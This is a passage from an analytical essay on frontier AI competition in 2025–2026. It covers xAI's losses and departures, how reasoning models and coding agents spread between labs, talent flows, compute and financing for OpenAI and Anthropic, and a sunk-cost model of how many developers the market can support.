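The expansion was expensive. SpaceX's AI business, which includes the social network X, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and spent another $12.7 billion on capital projects. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $7.7 billion on capital projects, about three quarters of SpaceX's total capital spending.

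SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). Bloomberg published two quite different interpretations that week. *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) presented the deal as a way to give a major boost to Musk's AI work. A day later, *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue.

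The accounts mostly support the second view. SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, which would not have covered the AI losses, let alone the new data centers. In June, the combined company raised money in the largest initial public offering on record, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). It renamed the AI unit SpaceXAI the following month.

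### The founders leave

Musk started xAI with 11 co-founders. In March 2026 he wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Six co-founders had left since January and only two remained, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. By March 28 those two had reportedly left as well. One of them, Manuel Kroiss, had led pretraining, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

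These departures came too late to explain xAI's decline. At the start of 2026, eight of the 11 were still there, and xAI was already more than eight points behind. The decline may have caused the departures, or the same problems inside the company may have caused both. The departures could still have slowed the development of later models.

### Renting chips to Anthropic

In May 2026 xAI's parent began renting chips to Anthropic, one of its main rivals. Anthropic took all of the first Colossus site, which has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Three months earlier Musk had called Anthropic "evil." Anthropic badly needed the capacity because it had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate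 of 80-fold in the first quarter, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) explained.

The full arrangement is larger than first announced. The prospectus lists about 325,000 chips across both Colossus sites, for which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. After the first three months, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX signed a similar deal with Google in June, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. In the second quarter, these cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the AI business's $2.56 billion in revenue, SiliconANGLE reported.

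Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes the data centers as a very valuable business and calculates that the Anthropic contract could pay back their cost in under a month. This seems far too optimistic, because the calculation uses a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which almost certainly leaves out the chips. SpaceX's capital spending on AI from January 2025 to March 2026 was $20.4 billion, more than 16 months of Anthropic's payments.

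SpaceX says it has enough capacity for both its customers and its own models. If so, a chip shortage was not holding Grok back. A less generous explanation for the deal is that xAI needed the money, though both could be true. The deal probably did not cause Grok's delays, since xAI had already missed its target for the next major model, Grok 5, before the rental began. But it moved a large block of computing from a developer that was falling behind to one that was about to take the lead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a month later, but it had probably finished most of the training when the deal began, and it said the new capacity would go to its subscribers.

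### Cursor and the wait for Grok 5

xAI's recovery relied on outside help. Musk had admitted early in 2026 that Grok was behind in coding, and aimed to catch up by the middle of the year. He hired two executives from Cursor, a company that makes a popular coding tool, and in April SpaceX bought an option on the whole company for $60 billion in shares. Walking away would have cost it $10 billion in fees. It wanted Cursor's data as well as its staff, because a record of how programmers write a request, reject an answer and try again is useful for training a coding model.

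SpaceX later agreed to buy Cursor, and the two companies trained Grok 4.5 together. In a post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk called it "an Opus-class model" but faster and cheaper. *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, by Peers, gave Cursor some of the credit.

Musk came close to meeting his deadline on coding. Grok 4.5 scored 76 on the Artificial Analysis index for coding agents, compared with 77 for Claude Fable 5 and 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also much cheaper than Fable 5, costing 31 cents per task on Artificial Analysis's main index, while Fable 5 cost $2.75. Its general ability had improved much less. It scored only 1.8 points higher on the ECI than Grok 4.20, which was released almost five months earlier.

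Grok 4.6 followed in August and added 2.3 points. xAI made it mainly by training the previous model for longer, using data generated by other AI models. Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4.6 level with GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol was almost five points ahead on the ECI. By November, no Grok model was in the Arena's top ten.

*Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, traces Grok 5's history. In November 2025, Musk said the model would have 6 trillion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), twice as many as Grok 4, and he planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In April, he said seven models were training at once on Colossus II, including one with 10 trillion parameters. In early December, Grok 5 was still not out, and xAI was still testing Grok 4.8.

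Musk also said that his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models, with help from people who had worked on Starlink and Starship. This is some of the best evidence about what went wrong, because a company with enough chips would be unlikely to spend that long on its software unless the old version used those chips inefficiently. On November 10 Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was worse than Claude Opus 5.5, and guessed that Grok 5 might beat Opus 5.5 in two or three months. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger model than Opus 5.5, the day before.

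### Management, talent or strategy

People usually explain these two stories in one of three ways: bad management, a shortage of talent or the wrong strategy.

Musk attributes xAI's problems to management, and the software rewrite supports his account. Meta's tenfold saving in computing also suggests that its training effort had been badly run. However, Zuckerberg and Musk were in charge during both the declines and the recoveries. If management was the problem, the fault was probably in how the labs under them worked, or in how long the two men took to notice.

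The talent explanation fits Meta better than xAI. Meta hired a new team at enormous cost and had a competitive model ten months later. xAI fell behind while most of its founders were still there and regained some ground after they had all left. Cursor's engineers may have made up for part of the loss.

Chinese developers released open models throughout 2025 and stayed much closer to the frontier than Meta did, which is evidence against critics who blame Meta's strategy of releasing open weights. Its slowness to adopt reasoning is a more convincing strategic mistake. Meta may also care less than its rivals about the difficult technical work that the ECI measures, because it mostly wants an assistant for its billions of users. That would fit its results on the Arena, but it would not explain Llama 4, which Meta promoted partly on its coding and reasoning scores.

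Meta changed its leaders, researchers, training methods and release policy at about the same time, so outsiders can't separate the effects of these changes. The explanation that best fits both Meta and xAI is that they lacked an organization able to turn chips into better models, and that bringing in new people was one way to build one.

Comparing Meta with Amazon and Mistral suggests that money can help a developer recover but isn't enough to put it near the front. Amazon has at least as much money as Meta, but its only model in Epoch's September table was almost 13 points behind the frontier when it came out in December 2024. Mistral had far less money. It was 2.5 points behind in July 2024, when Meta was 1.0 behind, and then fell back much as Meta did. By August 2026 it was 20 points behind and had not had a recovery like Meta's with Muse Spark. Meta's advertising income let it go a year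 without a competitive model and then pay for a fresh start.

A developer can get within six months of the frontier without spending as much as Meta or xAI. In August 2026 Moonshot was closer to the frontier than either of them, although it has spent only a small fraction of what they have.

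## Why a new method does not stay with one developer for long

Moonshot could probably get that close on so little money because it did not have to invent most of the methods it used. That is true to some degree of every developer near the frontier. If methods keep spreading quickly, no company can stay far ahead just by having a better idea, and the leading developers should stay close together. The best-documented example is the spread of reasoning models.

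### How reasoning spread

OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The first comparable model came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024), which previewed R1 on November 20 and reported that it matched o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems. Google followed on December 19 with an experimental "thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Willison's *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”* (2024) describes as Google's first model in the o1 style. xAI added reasoning with Grok 3 (*Grok 3 Beta*, 2025), and five days later Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) announced that company's first reasoning model. Willison's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) lists Mistral's and Meta's as the only big model families he could name that still lacked one. Meta did not have one until April 2026, when it released Muse Spark, which has a "thinking"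 mode that works on parts of a problem in parallel, according to Fortune (2026).

A developer's first reasoning model may not be as good as OpenAI's, so the table also uses Epoch AI's September scores to show when each developer first beat the full o1 of December 17, 2024.

| Developer | First reasoning model | Days after o1-preview | First model to outscore o1 | Days after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
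| DeepSeek | Nov 20, 2024 | 69 | V3.2-Exp, Sep 29, 2025 | 286 |
| Google DeepMind | Dec 19, 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 25, 2025 | 98 |
| xAI | Feb 19, 2025 | 160 | Grok 4, Jul 9, 2025 | 204 |
| Anthropic | Feb 24, 2025 | 165 | Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | 156 |
| Meta | Apr 8, 2026 | 573 | Muse Spark, Apr 8, 2026 | 477 |

Four rivals had the method within five and a half months, but they did not match o1 in the order they got it. DeepSeek was the first to have a reasoning model but took another 313 days to beat o1, by which time the frontier was at 150. Anthropic was the last of the four to have one but took only 87 more days to beat o1.

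Small errors in the scores affect some of these dates. If coming within a point of o1 counts as matching it, Anthropic did so after 69 days with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek after 162 days with an update to R1. DeepSeek still comes after Google and Anthropic.

The weaker o1-preview was easier to match. DeepSeek and Google passed its score after about 130 days, xAI after 160 (counting from Grok 3's public launch) and Anthropic after 165. All four developers caught up with the first version of the method at a similar speed, and differences between them appeared once OpenAI had scaled it up.

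OpenAI had the method to itself for longer than the release dates suggest. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck notes that an early form of o1 existed by November 2023, ten months before its release, so OpenAI had the method about a year before a rival showed it. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method.

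Some developers may have discovered the method independently. Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that the lab had worked on such planning systems for over a decade, starting with its Go-playing program AlphaGo (9to5Google, 2025). DeepSeek's 69 days also seem too short for a company to notice o1, work out the method and train a model from nothing. This makes little difference to the forecast, because a company can't keep a method to itself if its rivals are about to find it anyway.

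### Coding agents spread more slowly

A coding agent is a program that lets a model read, change and run software on its own. Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, on February 24, 2025. Channel Dive noted in May 2026 that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were both more than a year old, which suggests that Codex was out within about three months of Claude Code's preview. xAI released its first coding agent on May 14, 2026, 444 days after the preview (Bloomberg, *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic*, 2026). Meta released its first 527 days after the preview (SiliconANGLE, *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent*, 2026).

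xAI took nearly three times as long to copy a coding agent as it had taken to release a reasoning model, even though a coding agent is much easier to study than o1 was. Anyone could pay for Claude Code and watch it work, and OpenAI made Codex's code public. xAI evidently looked closely at its rivals. The Decoder's *x.AI plays catch-up with Grok Build, its first terminal-based coding agent* found that Grok Build offered much the same features, including a plan that the user approves step by step, and even accepted configuration files from other agents.

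Part of the explanation is that the product is bigger than it looks. Willison (2026) counted 950,933 lines of code in Codex and admitted that he hadn't realized how complex these programs were. An agent also needs a model that can use tools for a long time without going wrong. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its agent and used far more computing on coding tasks than before, according to the announcement Willison (2026) quotes in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*.

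The main reason was probably that xAI and Meta started late. If so, the 444 days mostly reflect how long xAI took to decide that professional programming mattered. It then caught up fast. Grok 4.5 was within four points of the best model on the Artificial Analysis coding index less than two months after Grok Build came out.

### Researchers who change employers

Researchers who change companies bring details that no announcement includes, such as which experiments failed. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Some were very senior, including Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate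 John Jumper, who left for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's departure.

Companies also hire whole groups. In May 2026 DeepMind agreed to pay about $100 million to license technology from the startup Contextual AI and hire more than 20 of its researchers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

The movement of staff between companies is lopsided, so it may not even out what they know. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for every one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, while DeepMind's fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to 2 in the summer of 2026. An earlier study by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which Fortune (2025) reported, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the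 reverse. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over two years, and OpenAI 67%.

In the summer of 2026, the company with the top model was probably learning more from its rivals' former staff than those rivals were learning from its former staff. Staff moving between companies can therefore add to a lead as well as reduce it.

The ratios do exaggerate the difference, because a company that is growing fast hires a lot of people. Zeki puts the average yearly growth of research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If those rates held in 2025, the share of staff that each company lost, compared with its headcount at the start of the year, was roughly:

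- Anthropic: 1.52 ÷ (22 − 1) = 7%
- OpenAI: 0.97 ÷ (5.7 − 1) = 21%

Anthropic still lost some people, and it only takes one to explain an idea to a new employer.

### Papers, products and suppliers

OpenAI's rivals could copy o1 without a paper explaining it. The launch post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), left out the details of the method but confirmed that reinforcement learning was behind the gains, and that more training and more thinking time kept improving the results. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this kind of news to the first four-minute mile, because other labs put much more effort into something once they know it can be done. DeepSeek's announcement ten weeks later included its own chart of mathematics scores rising with the length of the model's reasoning.

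A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about it at the time.

DeepSeek published its method with the full R1 in January 2025, and its license let other developers train new models on R1's answers, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. xAI and Anthropic released their own reasoning models within five weeks, too soon to have started from DeepSeek's paper. The paper was probably more useful to developers that started later.

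Knowledge of a method sometimes spreads before the paper appears. Buck gives the example of DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data.

There is less evidence about shared suppliers. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, also publishes Megatron-LM, software for training large models. Developers used that code as part of the basis for several early rivals to GPT-3, including Meta's OPT-175B. Companies that prepare training data, such as Scale AI, may also spread methods, since a contractor with several customers can see what each one requests. It is unclear how much know-how spreads this way.

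A developer can also train its own model on a rival model's answers, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens, and about 4 billion can be enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning to another model. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. Distillation mainly helps followers catch up, because they are learning from a model that already exists.

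### Attempts to keep methods secret

Developers have tried to restrict almost all of these channels, with mixed results.

In early 2025 DeepMind made it harder for its scientists to publish, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan adds that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. Six months is longer than any of the four rivals took to release a reasoning model, so the embargo could matter if methods spread mainly through papers. But Zeki's researchers think the new rules also made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish. If some of them left as a result, they took their knowledge with them.

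OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on the text. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* points out that within six months R1, Gemini Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were all showing their reasoning in full. A follower could therefore train on the reasoning from those models instead.

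Limits on copying ordinary answers are hard to enforce when millions of people use a model. Google has complained that someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract how it works, according to Fast Company Middle East. Keeping a model off the market, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, works better, but then the developer can't earn money from the public with it.

DeepMind also uses noncompete clauses, which stop people who leave from joining a rival for a set time. In Britain, people who work on Gemini often have to wait six months, and senior researchers may have to wait a year, former employees told Business Insider (TechSpot). A year is long enough for most of what a person knows to go out of date. However, California bans such clauses, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all based there. People have also left DeepMind for those three companies despite the clauses.

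Managers at the labs can limit what each employee knows. Buck thinks this has only a moderate effect, and that a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. *Lock down the labs*, part of Situational Awareness, argues for much stricter protection of algorithmic secrets, mainly to keep them from China. Measures strict enough to do that would probably also slow the spread of new methods between American companies.

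So far, there is little sign that secrecy is working better than it used to. GPT-6 Astra had a much better base model than its predecessors, but Claude Fable 5.2 outscored it about two months later. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had found the same improvements or different ones.

A bigger threat to this spread is that a leader could stop releasing its best models. Buck expects competition to keep companies releasing quickly for now, but thinks a company that felt safely ahead could wait. The spread of methods therefore depends partly on developers already being close to each other.

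### How long an algorithmic advantage lasts

No one has directly measured how long a new method stays with one developer, but there are several rough estimates. Buck asked himself how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job inside a frontier company. His median guess was 2.5 months, and the company employees he asked gave similar answers. This informal estimate covers everything that would help him make AI safer. He considers algorithms the least important part of that, so the figure is only loosely about them.

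Cloutier and colleagues tried to measure how quickly open language models catch up with closed ones. They divided the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, they ran benchmarks that were popular at the time on leading open and closed models, and checked how long the open models took to match the era's first closed model. That time halved from each era to the next.

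Three eras allow only two comparisons, though, and another choice of models could change the result. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader. When R1 passed o1-preview, for instance, the full o1 had been out for a month.

The Modern War Institute argues that AI breakthroughs now spread within months or even weeks. The spread of reasoning models supports the estimate of months. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need time to train a model with it, and Epoch AI uses three months as an illustration. Two to six months is a reasonable range for how long a capable company needs to catch up once a method is public. Any time the inventor kept the method secret adds to its lead.

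### Knowing a method and being able to use it

A developer needs skill and computing power as well as knowledge of a method. Epoch AI is skeptical that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in computing. If both sides learn the same method, the gap stays tenfold, and large labs can copy small ones as easily as the reverse. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could take finished methods from the leaders.

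DeepSeek's R1 was only about 2.5 months behind on the ECI, even though Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the computing used for o1 (the figure for o1 is speculative). DeepSeek did not stay that close, and by February 2026 it was more than eight months behind. A likely reason is that a new method needs little computing at first, so a small developer can get close, but then falls back as richer developers apply more computing to the method.

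Skill is harder to measure, but Meta's experience shows that it matters. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's reasoning models were "looking good" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By May, The Decoder thought Meta had missed the shift to reasoning. Meta released Muse Spark more than 14 months after Zuckerberg's remark, although it had known about the method and had plenty of chips throughout.

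The founders of Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, knew a great deal about building frontier models. But the company's best model in July 2026 scored 150.17, which put it more than 12 points, or over ten months, behind the frontier. The company has also struggled to keep its experts. Some of its researchers went to OpenAI in January (Fortune, 2026), and Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, reportedly also for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

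These cases are a good reason to doubt that shared methods will keep many developers close to the lead. That doubt is weaker for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have each turned a new method into a leading model. Among those three, a published or visible idea is unlikely to give its developer a lead of more than about six months.

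## How many frontier developers compute and capital can support

A developer that knows a method still needs the chips to use it, so structural parity also depends on several developers having similar amounts of computing power and enough money to keep adding more. Five American developers met these conditions at the end of 2025. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic drew closer together, no new company joined the group, and raising money became far easier for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

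### Computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer used for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the equivalent of one H100, the Nvidia chip Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts Google's newer TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s, based on how many calculations each chip can do per second.

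| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 3.3 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 4.8 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 9.0 |

The last column relies on Epoch's estimate that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a company with half of OpenAI's computing power is six months behind.

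These gaps are modest: even xAI had more than a third of OpenAI's computing power, whereas Epoch doubts that copying can overcome a tenfold gap. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because Epoch has to estimate how many of each company's chips go to its AI lab. Google DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI.

Anthropic has been catching up since then. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for the whole year, or an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Quartz (2026) reported that in April OpenAI was still telling investors it had more computing power than Anthropic, which was probably true. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* forecasts that both companies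 will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier.

xAI has gone the other way, since its parent now rents a large part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Anthropic could catch up this quickly because, like OpenAI, it rents nearly all of the hardware it uses. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Renting lets a developer with good credit expand without first spending years building data centers. This tends to keep the renters level with each other, as long as the owners will rent to all of them.

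Epoch AI calculates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Two of the five also run frontier labs. Anthropic depends especially heavily on Google. It has agreed to pay about $161 billion over five years to lease systems built on Google's chips, and about $115 billion to Google's cloud business, according to Parekh. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the company's prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

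Google has good reasons to keep supplying Anthropic, a rival that pays it this much and in which it owns shares. But how close the two companies stay depends partly on Google's commercial decision to do so.

### Who pays for it

Google and Meta pay for AI with profits from their other businesses. Alphabet made about $132 billion in net profit in 2025 and Meta about $60 billion, mostly from advertising. Neither company has to show that its AI lab makes money, and neither publishes the lab's costs separately.

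Even these companies have limited compute and capital. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the large cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and reported that this was still not enough to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that spending by the five big owners would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or slow their spending.

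OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to fund them, so they depend on customers and investors. The 2025 post *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* asked whether such companies' revenue would catch up with their need for capital before the capital ran out. The two companies now look very different in this respect.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In early 2025 it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, and by the second quarter of 2026 only 48 cents, Parekh found in the prospectus. That quarter brought its first operating profit in the period the filing covers. (Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is mostly an accounting charge, caused by the rising value of notes that convert into its shares.)

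OpenAI's revenue passed $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, including stock compensation, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $2.35 for each dollar of revenue.

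| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Latest operating result | loss of $13.5 billion (third quarter) | profit of $974 million (second quarter) |
| Funds | over $130 billion (end of September) | $122 to $132 billion (end of June) |
| Computing commitments | about $750 billion through 2030 | $630 to $800 billion |

Anthropic's cash and commitments appear as ranges because readers of its prospectus count them differently. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $122 billion in cash and $630 billion in commitments, while Parekh counts $131.7 billion in cash and about $800 billion in commitments.

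The commitments are the weak point in Anthropic's position. By Tully's count, it must pay 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic paid that evenly over five years, it would owe $88 billion a year, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion. Its computing costs also grew faster than its sales that quarter, back up to nearly 60 cents per dollar of revenue. The prospectus describes investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*).

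### Why a larger market may not hold more companies

AI revenue is growing very fast. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales extrapolated to a full year) tripled in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic's more than tripled in a single quarter. But a much larger market often doesn't have room for more companies, for reasons the economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

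A sunk cost is money that a company can't get back if it leaves the market. Training a model is a sunk cost because an outdated model is worth almost nothing, but serving users is not, because that cost falls when they leave. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training and the rest to serve users.

Sutton's argument turns on whether companies can win customers by raising their sunk costs. Suppose first that they can't. AI customers bring in $12 billion a year in profit before training costs, every developer has to spend exactly $1 billion on training, and the developers share the market equally. Twelve of them can break even. If the market doubles, there is room for 24. (In practice, a crowd of sellers would push prices down, so both numbers would be lower.)

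Now suppose that each developer decides how much to spend, and that spending more produces a better model, which attracts customers. A developer that spends x gets a share of the market in proportion to x^r. With r at 1.5, a company that spends twice as much as a rival gets 2.8 times as many customers. If there are n equal developers and the market is worth V, each does best by spending:

r × V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

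In a $12 billion market with three developers, the formula implies that each spends $4 billion. Each also earns $4 billion, a third of the market, so all three just break even. With four developers, each would spend about $3.4 billion but earn only $3 billion, so all four would lose money and one would do better to leave.

If the market grows tenfold, to $120 billion, the three developers raise their spending to $40 billion each and still break even. A fourth would push all of them into losses, so the larger market still supports only three. A company that entered now with $4 billion, once a leader's budget, would win about 1% of the market and lose more than two thirds of its money.

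In this example the largest number of developers that can break even is r ÷ (r − 1), which does not depend on the size of the market at all:

| r | Customers won by spending twice as much as a rival | Most developers that can break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 times as many | no limit |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times as many | 6 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | 3 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 times as many | 2 |

This simple contest model is less general than Sutton's. He showed that if customers respond strongly enough to quality, and companies can keep spending to improve it, at least one company will keep a sizable share however large the market becomes. He tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries and found that larger markets could hold many small sellers in industries that advertised little. But where companies competed through advertising, which is also a sunk cost, a few companies dominated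 even the largest markets.

### Budgets that grow several-fold a year

Frontier AI looks like an extreme case of this escalation. Anthropic's spending on computing, which includes serving customers as well as training, rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. A startup that raised $1.1 billion could have matched that spending for two and a half years at the 2023 rate, but for only ten days at the 2026 rate.

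Spending can't keep rising this fast for long. If OpenAI's spending tripled each year, it would go from $50 billion in 2026 to $450 billion in 2028. If Anthropic's quadrupled each year, it would reach a rate of about $640 billion a year by the autumn of 2028. Together they would need over $1 trillion a year, well above the nearly $700 billion all the big cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. OpenAI's commitments imply a slowdown, since tripling each year would use up $650 billion of its $750 billion by the end of 2028, with two years still to go.

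Epoch AI points out that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. The leading developers' computing power can therefore grow faster than the total supply for a while, as they take a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, each can keep growing at the old rate only by taking computing power from the others.

### How well the theory fits AI

Everything in the example depends on r, which nobody has measured for AI. Customers do seem willing to switch developers. Quartz reported that by April 2026, Anthropic's share of American companies' AI spending had risen to 40%, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%. This suggests that a better product wins a lot of business quickly, which would leave room for only a few developers.

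But OpenAI lost that business while it had about one and a half times Anthropic's computing power, so more spending did not bring it more customers. Test scores don't reliably win customers either. GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI in November, but people inside OpenAI blamed Astra's disappointing debut for flat sales, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. If spending is only loosely connected to sales, r is lower and the market can support more companies.

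Sutton added an exception in a later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998). An industry can spend heavily on research and still hold many companies if their products meet separate needs, because spending on one product then wins few customers from another. AI has some of this separation, with OpenAI strongest among consumers and Anthropic among businesses, but it is limited because a developer can sell the same model to a programmer, a hospital and a student. OpenAI's president said in November that businesses now bring in most of its revenue, so even those two increasingly compete for the same customers.

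Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra applied similar reasoning to language models in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They described a fiercely competitive market whose costs nevertheless favor a few large companies. One training run can serve any number of customers, and one model can do many kinds of work, so the company with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. Their two main concerns were that the market could tip, with one company's advantage growing until rivals gave up, and that companies that own data centers or popular software could favor their own models.

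Since then, the market has shifted toward Anthropic, but no company has come to dominate it. Anthropic was behind in 2024 and had the higher revenue two years later, which would be hard to explain if an early lead in customers were decisive. Ownership of data centers is a stronger concern. So far the owners have mostly wanted to rent to everyone, but they could change their minds if capacity became scarcer or a tenant became too strong a competitor.

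A common objection to worries about concentration is that close copies will compete away the leader's profits. Moonshot and DeepSeek sell models a few months behind the leader's for much less, so a leader can't charge enough to pull far ahead.

The objection is partly right, but cheap copies don't make room for more developers at the frontier. If they cut the profit in the example from $12 billion to $6 billion, only six companies, instead of 12, can cover the fixed $1 billion training cost. In the version where developers choose their budgets, three still survive, but each can afford only $2 billion. Copies can therefore slow the leaders down. They can also create many followers, because copying costs less, but the number of companies paying for the most expensive research stays the same or falls.

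As of late 2026, the companies making copies weren't earning most of the money. Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Anthropic also made a profit in the second quarter, when several cheaper models were within about six months of its own. But there are some signs of pressure. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 100% in the second quarter to 45% in the third.

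### New entrants

If Sutton's logic applies, new companies should struggle even when they have famous founders and raise large sums, and they have struggled. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts with AI, reviewed several of these companies in October 2026.
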